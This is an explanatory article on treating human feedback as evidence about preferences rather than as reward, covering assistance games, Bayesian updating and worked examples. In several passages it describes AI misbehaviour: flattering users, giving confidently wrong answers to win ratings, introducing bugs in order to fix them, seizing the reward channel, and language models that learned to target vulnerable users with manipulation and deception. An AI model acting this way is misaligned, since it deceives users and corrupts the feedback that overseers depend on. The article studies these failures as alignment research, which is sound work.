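# Treating human feedback as evidence about preferences rather than as reward to maximize

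## What is the difference between maximizing feedback and learning from it?

People who build AI systems rarely have a formula for what they want a system to do, so they rely on human feedback. Feedback here means anything a person does that carries information about what they want, such as ratings, comparisons, corrections, instructions, and choices. A feedback maximizer chooses whatever it expects to get the best ratings. A Bayesian assistant instead assigns probabilities to what the person might want, updates them on feedback, and tries to satisfy the person's wants whether or not that earns a good rating.

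Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a local bridge opened. The chatbot answers "1931" without hedging, but the bridge opened in 1937. The user has no particular reason to doubt the answer and clicks thumbs-up.

Suppose a user gives a good rating to an answer that confidently states a wrong date. An assistant that maximizes feedback learns to produce more flat, confident dates. A Bayesian assistant treats the rating as evidence about the user's preferences, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the user was in a position to know. If the user looked up the date, saw that it was wrong and still rated the answer well, the rating is odd but informative, since it may mean they only wanted the rough era. If they couldn't check the date, the rating is almost no evidence about whether they find wrong dates acceptable.

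Some vocabulary makes this exact. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions given what it has seen. A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action, so that "better" means a higher number. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with a person in a garden, for whom smelling a rose has positive reward (though not the hundredth time in a row) and a thorn in the finger has negative reward. The assistant cannot observe the user's reward function, so it considers several candidates, each labelled by a value of the reward parameters θ. The prior is the probability it gives each candidate before any feedback. The human model is its assumption about how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the person wants and has seen. The posterior is the probability of each candidate afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

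P(θ | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | θ) × P(θ)

In an example with invented numbers, the chatbot starts with a 90% probability that the user wants the true date and a 10% probability that the user only wants a quick, confident answer, even if it is wrong. The chatbot has since learned that 1931 was wrong. Its human model predicts that a user who only wants a confident answer clicks thumbs-up 90% of the time, while a user who wants the true date and can check it approves of a wrong one only 10% of the time. A thumbs-up then raises the probability that the user only wants confidence from 10% to 50%, because the products of prior and likelihood are equal (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). If the user can't check, a wrong date looks the same as a right one, and even a user who cares about the truth might click thumbs-up about 80% of the time. The products are then 0.09 and 0.72, and the probability rises only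 from 10% to 11%.

A feedback maximizer and a Bayesian assistant can calculate the same probabilities but use them differently. The maximizer could calculate the same 11%, then use it to predict that another confident guess has about an 81% chance of getting a click from a user who cannot check. If admitting that it does not know would get fewer clicks than that, it will guess again. The Bayesian assistant uses the 11% to work out what would serve the user, which is most likely the right date, or an admission that it does not know the date.

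### Where the rating enters

In practice there are three arrangements, and they differ in the job that the rating does.

The most direct way to use human feedback is to treat the rating as the reward. A thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. David Silver and Richard Sutton came close to this in a 2025 preprint on systems that learn from experience. For a user who wants to get fitter, their system would follow measurable signals such as heart rate and step count, and the user's reported satisfaction would adjust how it combines them. In the passage quoted in the critical essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, user feedback is the top-level goal.

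Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a reward model between the human feedback and the policy. People compare pairs of outputs, a network learns to predict which outputs people will prefer, and developers then train a policy to score highly on those predictions. The ratings serve as evidence when the network is trained to generalize from them, but the network's output then becomes the policy's target. If the people who rated bridge dates could not check them, the network will tend to predict high marks for confident wrong dates, and the policy will learn to supply them.

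A Bayesian assistant uses human ratings only to update its beliefs about a hidden reward function, and it is scored on that hidden reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with RLHF, which learns a reward function and then optimizes it. The Bayesian assistant instead treats the reward function as an unknown part of its environment. The formal version is an assistance game, a cooperative game in which the person and the assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. Recent papers that use assistance games include *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

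Russell illustrates this sense of "informs" with a household robot that can learn, by watching its owner every morning, that the owner wants coffee. The robot isn't meant to want coffee itself. Its objective is always to do well by the owner, and it learns more about what that involves by watching.

Under the first two arrangements, training a system on ratings does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue ratings. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, compares a reward signal in many cases to a setting for how strongly each example changes the system. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he points out that the theorems proving that a system ends up maximizing its reward hold only under certain conditions. A feedback maximizer is therefore an idealization. It describes the behaviour that the training score favours, and how closely a particular trained system matches it has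 to be tested.

### Russell's claim about reward signals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known case for the third arrangement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* summarizes the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Clicking thumbs-up is human behaviour, so under these principles it gives the machine information about preferences and has no value in itself.

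Russell (2017) made the point more bluntly in conference slides two years before the book. He wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, has its mathematics wrong because "reward signals are not actual rewards". A reward signal is a human action that provides information about the true reward.

He was answering a worry called wireheading. In the textbook picture, reward reaches the system through an outside channel, such as a sensor, a button, or a database of ratings. A capable enough system that aims at a high number could take over the channel and set the number itself. Under the textbook definition of the problem, this is not a mistake, because a high number is the goal.

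If the signal only carries information, tampering with it no longer helps the agent. According to the slides, "Hijacking the mechanism loses information". A driver who jams the fuel gauge at full gets no closer to home and can no longer tell when to stop for petrol. According to companion slides by Russell (2017), treating the signal as information rather than reward avoids the wireheading problem.

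*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) addresses the same problem as Russell's work. It describes agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function (a rule for scoring states of the world).

The argument depends heavily on the assistant's model of the human. An assistant that seized the rating button but still treated each press as a message from the user would become highly confident in a wrong view of what the user wants. Russell's conclusion requires a model that accounts for who is pressing the button, and relabelling the signal as evidence does not by itself provide one.

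Treating a message as evidence also lets an assistant learn more than the message literally says. Rohin Shah, who summarized the book for his Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to buy a cup of coffee. The request implies that the person believes there is reasonably priced coffee nearby. If there is none, the assistant should go back and ask rather than travel hundreds of miles to get it. A system scored on completing the request has no reason to consider that implication.

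### Do people mean their praise as reward?

Russell's claim is about how a machine ought to interpret feedback. Whether people intend their feedback to be interpreted that way is a question for psychology. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) observed in *Social is special* that psychologists have often assumed they don't. On the usual view, praise and blame work through the same learning mechanisms as any other pleasant or unpleasant consequence, and a teacher who praises is giving out incentives.

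*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of whether people give feedback as a message or as an incentive. The two are hard to tell apart when the lesson is a single action, since a treat for pressing a lever fits both. So the experimenters looked for cases where people's feedback gave the learner a net gain in reward for a loop of actions that ended where it started. Such feedback can make sense as a message, but it fails as an incentive because a learner maximizing reward would keep repeating the loop.

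One illustration is a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk up a path to the house and keep off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for every step towards the house. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean "that was the right step", he learns the route. If he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he should keep walking up and down the path and never go inside.

The experiments used a grid of nine tiles, with the start at the bottom left, the house at the top right and four garden tiles to avoid. A policy assigns one direction to every tile except the house, which makes 2,592 possible policies. The researchers defined two kinds of learner. The reward-maximizing learner chooses actions to maximize the total feedback it expects over time. The other, which they call action-signaling, starts with a prior over the policies the teacher might have in mind and updates it using Bayes' rule,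 assuming that teachers tend to reward correct actions and punish incorrect ones.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each rated single steps by 24 virtual dogs on a scale from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The feedback from 36 of the participants created at least one profitable loop. For loops that included punishment, the researchers relied on each participant's own judgement of whether a dog would prefer the whole sequence to nothing, rather than converting scoldings into points. One six-step circuit through the garden and back to the start earned the dog 1.20 on average, on a scale where treats are worth 1. A follow-up with 80 people tested whether the labels were the cause. With purely physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), 36 of 40 created a loop, and with purely verbal feedback, 35 of 40 did.

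Teachers were slow to stop rewarding intermediate steps once the learner had the idea. After two perfect days of training, the six-step circuit still yielded a net reward of 0.67. After seven perfect days, the net reward was 0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although people were still rewarding the intermediate steps. This is the weakest part of the evidence against the incentive view, since the particular loop tested did eventually stop yielding a net reward.

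The strongest part is the third set of experiments, in which people trained live algorithms over ten simulated days. Each of the three versions had 180 participants, spread over four reward-maximizing and two action-signaling learners. In the first version, people taught every learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signaling learners reliably went on into the house. The reward-maximizing learners had found loops that kept earning them reward, and people did not cut their rewards any further in response. All six algorithms could learn the task from simulated teachers who gave large rewards for reaching the house and punished backward steps. The better an algorithm was at maximizing reward, the worse people did at teaching it. This main result held when the algorithms' random exploration was removed or when a four-year-old boy replaced the dog.

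People's feedback can be a bad description of what they want when it is treated as reward, and a stronger optimizer makes the mismatch worse. It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Participants were teaching virtual dogs on nine tiles, and a thumbs-up on a single answer is the lever-press case, where loops cannot arise. Loops could arise over a long conversation or a multi-step task. For instance, an assistant that earned praise for each bug it fixed could earn more by introducing bugs and then fixing them.

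The researchers grouped people in the first experiment by their pattern of feedback. One cluster of 15 rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, while another cluster of 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. A Bayesian learner that assumed everyone taught like the first cluster would take the second cluster's praise for a backward step as a sign that going backward was correct.

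On how punishment is received, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) similarly reported that people expect harmless punishments that carry a message to work as well as harmful ones.

### TAMER and COACH

Some machine-learning researchers had already noticed that treating human feedback as ordinary reward causes problems. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the person's feedback on each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, ignoring any feedback that might come later. Because it does not look ahead, it will not plan to repeat a loop of actions to collect more feedback. Ho and colleagues note, however, that such short-sighted learners generalize poorly to future actions. In his review of *Human Compatible*, Turner defends a similar rule, which is to estimate the rating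 a person would give each action after considering it at length and choose the action with the highest estimate. He thinks that errors in those estimates would almost certainly not turn the system against the person, whereas the uncertainty-based approach needs each of several components to be right enough.

COACH, published in 2017 by James MacGlashan, Ho, Littman and others, treats feedback as indicating how much better or worse an action was than the learner's current behaviour. If that is right, praise should decrease as the learner improves. In the dog experiments it did, though not to zero.

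Neither method assigns probabilities to what the person might want. The action-signaling learners come closer, but they infer a policy rather than the preferences behind it. If the path floods, a dog that has learned only "up, up, right, right" is stuck, while a dog that has learned that the house is good and the flowerbeds are bad can look for another way round.

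## How does an assistance game work?

Part of the idea behind assistance games predates the name. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli studied problems in which a person and a computer assistant take turns acting. Both see everything that happens, but the assistant cannot see the person's goal. In one example, the person walks through a building to a destination, and the assistant saves them effort by opening the right doors ahead of them. The model includes a rule for how a person with each goal behaves, and the assistant treats that rule as fixed, like the layout of the building.

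In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, an observer watches someone act and infers which reward function would explain their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made that person a second player, who can choose actions with the observer in mind. Most researchers now call this an assistance game, and trained systems such as *AssistanceZero* start from the same definition.

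### The definition

An assistance game has these parts:

- A set of states s, which describe the world at a given moment. Both players see the state in full, though later work changes this so that the person sees only part of it.
- A set of actions for the person, aᴴ, and another for the assistant, aᴿ.
- A transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the current state and what both players did.
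- A set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that gives a number to each state and pair of actions.
- A prior P₀(s, θ) over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance draws a state and a value of θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

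E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

Both players aim to maximize this total. Both policies can depend on the history of the game so far, but only the person's can also depend on θ. The history does not include the reward, so the assistant never observes it.

In the 2016 version, the players act at the same time in each step. In others, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person moves first and the assistant sees the move before acting. The example below uses that order.

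### One round, with a correction

Suppose an assistant books a user's train journeys. The user is either thrifty or hurried, and the assistant's prior is 80% thrifty. On the way out there is a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one. The kind the user prefers is worth 3 to them and the other kind is worth 0. The assistant books the slow train. The user can leave the booking alone or change it, and changing it takes effort that costs them 1. (These numbers are invented.)

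The assistant needs a human model to interpret what the user does next. A common choice makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

With β = 0, the person acts at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the best action. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) base their model of the person on a rule of this kind in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Here β is 1, and the user changes the booking.

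| | Value of leaving it | Value of changing it | Probability of a change | Prior | Prior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty user | 3 | −1 | 1.8% | 80% | 0.014 |
| Hurried user | 0 | 2 | 88.1% | 20% | 0.176 |

Dividing 0.176 by the sum of the last column gives a 92% probability that the user is hurried. Before this one correction, the assistant thought the user was probably thrifty.

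The assistant then has to book the return, so it averages each option's value over θ, using the new probabilities. The fast train is worth 0.92 × 3, or about 2.77, and the slow train about 0.23. If there were also a third train worth 2 to either kind of user, the assistant would choose it whenever the probability of "hurried" was between one third and two thirds. It would not choose that train here, because the probability is 0.92.

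If the user had left the booking alone, that would also have been evidence, cutting the probability that the user is hurried from 20% to about 3%. The correction lowers the shared total only by the user's effort, so the assistant has a reason to make corrections unnecessary but no reason to prevent or ignore them. The same calculation applies when the user corrects the assistant by switching it off, as long as the assistant's model of the user is right.

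### Tracking a belief

Once the human model is fixed, the assistant can treat the person as part of its environment. The model gives the probability of each action the person might take, based on θ, the state and the assistant's last action. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with one decision-maker, the assistant, and one hidden variable, θ.

The standard result for POMDPs is that the decision-maker can forget the details of the past as long as it keeps its belief, meaning the current probability of each hidden possibility. If two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, the same action is best after both. In the train example, the belief is a single number.

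Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the reduction works even when nobody fixes the person's policy in advance. Their argument uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a table with one action for each possible θ. The person then takes the action listed for their own θ. Because θ is the only private information, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with just |S| × |Θ| hidden states. In general team problems, each player also has a private history that the other must reason about, and those problems are exponentially harder.

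Planning is difficult because the number of possible tables grows exponentially with the number of candidate values of θ. With five actions and ten candidate values, there are 5¹⁰ tables, nearly ten million, to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information about the game to remove this exponential factor from the planning step. Its method also drops the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

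Even when the human's policy is fixed, the problem can be very hard, because each action changes what the assistant will learn next, so it has to plan over future beliefs as well as future states. Fern and Tadepalli proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic. No one knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems. But their proof uses unusual games in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

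They also found a restricted class of games in which a simple rule does well. The assistant offers help with one action at a time, and the person accepts the offer if it suits their goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. The rule is to offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by the prior. Each ignored offer then rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the person is equally likely to want any of eight folders, the assistant can be wrong at most three times. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the prior, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty.

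Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They measure success by comparing the total reward with what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

Someone also has to supply the prior and the human model, and the definition assumes that the person already knows θ. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a former collaborator of Hadfield-Menell's describes trying to drop that assumption, so that people had to learn what they liked from experience. The assistant then needed a probability distribution over the person's probability distribution. The standard solvers scaled very badly, so the team trained a neural network in simulation instead. The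 collaborator concludes that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models, which is part of why cruder reward models won out.

### Teaching and asking

The person teaches and the assistant learns because they share a score and only the person knows θ. The definition of the game doesn't require either behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate an assistance game with a toy problem about office supplies. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, and working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02.

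But the assistant will take two staples as a sign that it should make 90 staples. The 92 staples are worth 92 × (1 − θ), or 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 on their own move, but the assistant then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. Making one of each is the better first move whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A person working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

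The person's best behaviour therefore violates an assumption built into many learning systems, that people demonstrate a task by simply doing it as well as they can. The researchers measured the effect with simulated teachers who steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding spots. The "expert" teacher went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the "instructive" teacher also visited other good spots, which gave the robot a much better estimate of the rewards across the grid. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the instructive teacher produced better results on every measure, even though the robot's algorithm was designed for ordinary demonstrations.

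The instructive teacher did best when the robot assumed that the person's actions were moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it cannot distinguish the many reward functions that predict the same path.

The same calculation determines when the assistant should ask a question. In the train example, suppose the assistant can ask at the outset whether the user is thrifty or hurried, and the user answers truthfully. Knowing the answer makes the two journeys worth 6 in total, while booking the slow train and waiting to see whether the user changes it is worth about 5.58 on average. The assistant should therefore ask if the burden of the question on the user is less than 0.42, and otherwise book the slow train and let the user correct it. This requires no separate reward for asking questions. De Peuter and Kaski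 use the same kind of reasoning to choose advice. Their assistant learns more from a suggestion that different kinds of people would react to very differently than from one that everybody would accept.

A helper can sometimes infer what another agent wants from its inaction. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) trained two artificial agents together, one that knew which objects were good to collect and a helper that did not. If the first object to appear was bad, the informed agent stayed still, and the helper inferred that the other kind was good and collected those. With the helper, the informed agent took about 4 actions per episode instead of about 29, and its reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of a possible 10. Because the two agents learned together, they could settle on a private code much more easily than they could have with a stranger.

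*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects to relying on the game's solutions because an efficient solution might simply have the user transmit θ to the agent at the start, after which both would do ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a fair reading of the mathematics. The game would be nearly trivial if a person could write θ down, but in practice people can't. The game shows that communicating would help, but not how someone could communicate something as complicated as their preferences.

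### Learning first, or learning while helping

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance games with the two-phase approach used in RLHF, which learns a reward function and then optimizes it. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns about the reward and acts to increase it, so it can consider how its actions will affect what it learns, as well as what it expects to learn later.

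In the main illustration, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and the person is too busy to answer questions. All three pies use the same dough, so the robot can make the dough, wait, and ask about the filling when the person is free. A system that learns preferences in one phase and acts in another can't do this. It must either wait for answers before starting or end the learning phase early and choose the filling by its best guess.

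In the office-supplies game, once no more evidence can arrive, the assistant does best by acting on the average θ in its belief. If all it knows is that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, it should behave exactly as if θ were 1/6.

A robot with the merged policy also asks fewer unnecessary questions. In another version of the example, the person wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and the robot does not know whether wormy apples should go in the compost or the bin. With the merged policy, it asks only if it finds worms. A robot that must finish learning before it starts cooking has to either ask about worms it may never find or start cooking without knowing the answer. De Peuter and Kaski cite the same paper for the general point that an assistant can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions.

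The merged policy can also learn from what the person does for their own reasons, such as taking out a pie dish, because those actions happen while it is working. A separate learning phase could include such observations, but only from before the work began.

These were small simulated kitchens, and the advantages depend on the assistant planning well under uncertainty, which takes the most computation. De Peuter and Kaski point out that earlier assistance methods also assume the assistant already knows everything that shapes the person's behaviour, including any biases, except their reward function. Their assistant has to infer the biases as well, and it mostly gives advice, so the person can reject a bad suggestion.

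### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

A reward function that a designer writes by hand is feedback too, and in inverse reward design the system treats it as evidence. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, applies Bayes' rule to it:

P(θ | written reward, test setting) ∝ P(written reward | θ, test setting) × P(θ)

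The human model now describes the designer. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, judged by their true standard θ, in the setting they had in mind.

Suppose the designer of the train assistant wrote a reward that counts only price and travel time, and tested it on daytime trains. After release, the assistant finds a cheap night train that arrives at three in the morning. Taken literally, the written reward favors this train. But no train in the tests arrived at that hour, so a designer who hated arriving at three would have written the same reward as one who didn't care. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about night arrivals, and the assistant should keep its prior. If it gives a 30% chance that a night arrival is worth −8 to the user, and the saving is worth 1, the expected result is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so it should choose another train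 or ask.

If the designer had tested the reward on night trains and still left out arrival times, the omission would be evidence that they don't matter. The method relies on the assistant having at least one candidate θ that gives weight to arrival times. If none does, Bayesian updating will never make the assistant hesitate.

### Games that take one move

In July 2026, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac identified a class of assistance games that can be solved exactly with little computation, because a single action by the person reveals θ. Their example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is a block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the assistant will each add one more. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

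Suppose the person puts a block at the side. The usual human model assumes that they act as if they were building alone. Someone who wants the low shape has to go to the side, so the probability is 1. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so the probability is 1/2. If b is the assistant's prior for the low shape, Bayes' rule gives:

P(low | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

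With b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the assistant puts its own block on top, which makes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the assistant would have been sure they wanted the tall shape and would have added its block at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, someone who wants the low shape has no move that gets it. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.

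Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, adds one round in which the person and the assistant reason about each other. It starts with the assistant just described, except that it sometimes makes mistakes in its reply. The method then works out what a person would do if they expected that assistant. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, since the assistant is less likely to misunderstand, and someone who wants the low shape does better to start at the side. Finally, it works out how an assistant should respond to a person who reasons this way. This assistant can be certain that a block at the side means the low shape, whatever the prior was, as long as it was above zero.

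If the first assistant never made mistakes, then with b below 1/3 both opening moves would lead to equally good results, and the person would have no reason to prefer one as a signal.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round gives an optimal solution of the whole game under two conditions. Every goal needs signalling actions that no other goal shares, and signalling must leave the pair as well off as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its number of steps grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The guarantee does not apply if a signal fits two goals or leaves the pair worse off, as making one of each did in the office-supplies game.

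The proof also assumes a person who reasons perfectly and knows what the signals mean. Lazarski and Fisac argue that an assistant of this kind responds better to people's cues even when its model of them is inaccurate. In their example, though, it can do worse with people who give no thought to the assistant. Suppose 20% of people want the low shape, and those who want the tall shape start at the side half the time. The usual assistant always ends up with the tall shape, so it is right for 80% of people. The new one is right for everyone who wants the low shape but only half of those who want the tall one, or 60% overall. But with the new assistant, anyone who learns the signals can get either shape, whatever the assistant believed at the start.

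## Why would an assistant that treats approval as evidence not seek approval?

An assistant in an assistance game still has a use for ratings, because they carry information about θ. It might seem to follow that it would still fish for good ones. The argument that it would not has four steps:

1. The assistant's return (the total reward that it tries to maximize) depends on θ and on what happens in the world. The rating does not appear in it.
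2. A rating can therefore affect the return only by changing the assistant's beliefs about θ, and through them its next action.
3. The assistant cannot expect to push its beliefs in a direction of its own choosing.
4. More informative feedback never lowers the return the assistant expects, and flattery makes feedback less informative.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition of the game. Steps 3 and 4 need short proofs, and an example makes them easier to understand.

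### Two plans

A user wants either plan A or plan B for a new kitchen, and the assistant gives each a 50% chance. It shows the user plan A, gets a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and then carries out one of the plans. The return is 1 if the user wanted that plan and 0 otherwise. (These numbers, like the ones below, are invented.)

If the assistant presents plan A and asks plainly whether this is what the user had in mind, a user who wants A approves with probability 0.9 and a user who wants B approves with probability 0.2. If it adds that people with the user's good taste usually choose this plan, both users approve with probability 0.95.

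| | Chance of approval | Belief in A after approval | Belief in A after disapproval | Chance of carrying out the right plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | 55% | 0.82 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Flatter | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

A feedback maximizer compares 0.95 with 0.55 and flatters.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

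The Bayesian assistant looks at the last column. If it asks a plain question and gets a thumbs-up, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B, so its belief in A rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. After a thumbs-down, the products are 0.05 and 0.40, so its belief in A falls to 0.11. It therefore carries out A after a thumbs-up and B after a thumbs-down. It is right when the user wants A and approves (0.45) or wants B and disapproves (0.40), for a total of 85%.

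If the assistant flatters the user and gets a thumbs-up, the prior times the likelihood is 0.475 for both plans, so it still believes they are equally likely and has to guess. It therefore asks plainly instead, although this gets it far fewer thumbs-ups.

### The expected belief is the current belief

Step 3 says that the assistant's beliefs, averaged over all the feedback it might get, must equal the beliefs it has now. For any action a and possible feedback f:

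Σ_f P(f | a) × P(θ | f, a) = Σ_f P(θ, f | a)

= P(θ | a) = P(θ)

The first line uses the definition of conditional probability. The second sums over every f and uses the fact that the assistant's choice of action neither changes θ nor reveals anything about it. In the example, 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 = 0.5, which is the prior.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares learning from feedback to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change a person's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering with the feedback is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's own eyes while looking.

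This fixes only the assistant's average belief after it hears the answer. According to LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. So an assistant can choose a question that will probably raise its belief in A. Suppose it words the question so that users who want A approve 98% of the time and users who want B approve 88% of the time. Then 93% of the time it gets a yes and its belief in A rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the other 7% of the time its belief falls to 0.14. The assistant carries out the right plan only 55% of the time, so it has no reason to prefer this question to the plain one.

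The result also holds when the assistant would be better off if the user wanted A. Suppose A is easier to do well, so it is worth 2 to a user who wants it, while B is worth 1 to a user who wants B. A thumbs-up is now good news, since the assistant expects a return of 1.64 after a thumbs-up and 0.89 after a thumbs-down. But asking plainly still gives a higher expected return than flattering, at 0.55 × 1.64 + 0.45 × 0.89 = 1.3. If the assistant flatters, it learns nothing and carries out A because A is worth more, for an expected return of 1.0.

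Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, prove a general version. If the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change, then the reward function it expects to learn, on average, is the same whatever policy it follows. They call such learning uninfluenceable. ("When can a system steer what it learns about its own goal?" deals with learning that lacks this property.)

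### More information never hurts a single decision-maker

Step 4 rests on I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let V(a | f) be the return the assistant expects from action a after feedback f, and let a₀ be the action it would have taken without feedback. It can still take a₀ after hearing the feedback, so choosing the best action each time does at least as well:

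Σ_f P(f) × maxₐ V(a | f) ≥ Σ_f P(f) × V(a₀ | f) = V(a₀)

The final equality follows from the expected-belief result, because V is an average over θ weighted by the assistant's beliefs. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) derives the theorem this way. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for an agent that acts over a long history.

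Good's theorem compares some feedback with none, so we need a definition of "more informative" to compare a plain answer with a flattered one. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses one from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who saw only the first could generate the second from it, rolling dice if necessary. A plain answer is at least as informative as a flattered one because anyone can ignore the plain answer and report a thumbs-up 95% of the time. No one can recover the plain answer from the flattered one. An assistant that has the plain answer can therefore copy any strategy that uses the flattered one, so it can't do worse.

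In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) list the conditions for Good's theorem. The evidence must cost nothing, and the decision-maker's acts must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The decision-maker must also follow through on its plans, and its probabilities must be well-behaved (for example, they must add up to 1). In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restrictions. Someone who finds out about their own surprise party can dress for it, but the party will no longer be a surprise.

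For an assistant, the most common exception is that asking takes up the user's time, which is why the train-booking assistant asked only when the answer was worth that time. The theorem also assumes a single decision-maker, and it can appear to fail when two players know different things ("Can a helpful assistant gain by hiding information?").

### The same argument with arrows

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion without probabilities, using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a reason to influence something only if its actions can affect that thing and the thing in turn affects its reward. For a feedback maximizer, arrows run from the action to the rating and from the rating straight to the reward. For a Bayesian assistant, every path from the rating to the reward passes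 through the assistant's own later actions, so its only reason to influence the rating is to make it more informative about θ.

The proof needs three assumptions: ratings have no other effects on the world, θ affects the world only through the assistant's actions, and the person's reward does not depend on the ratings. Public reviews could violate the first assumption. If good reviews brought an assistant more computing time, it could use that time to serve its user better, so it would have a reason to seek good reviews even though its return depends only on θ.

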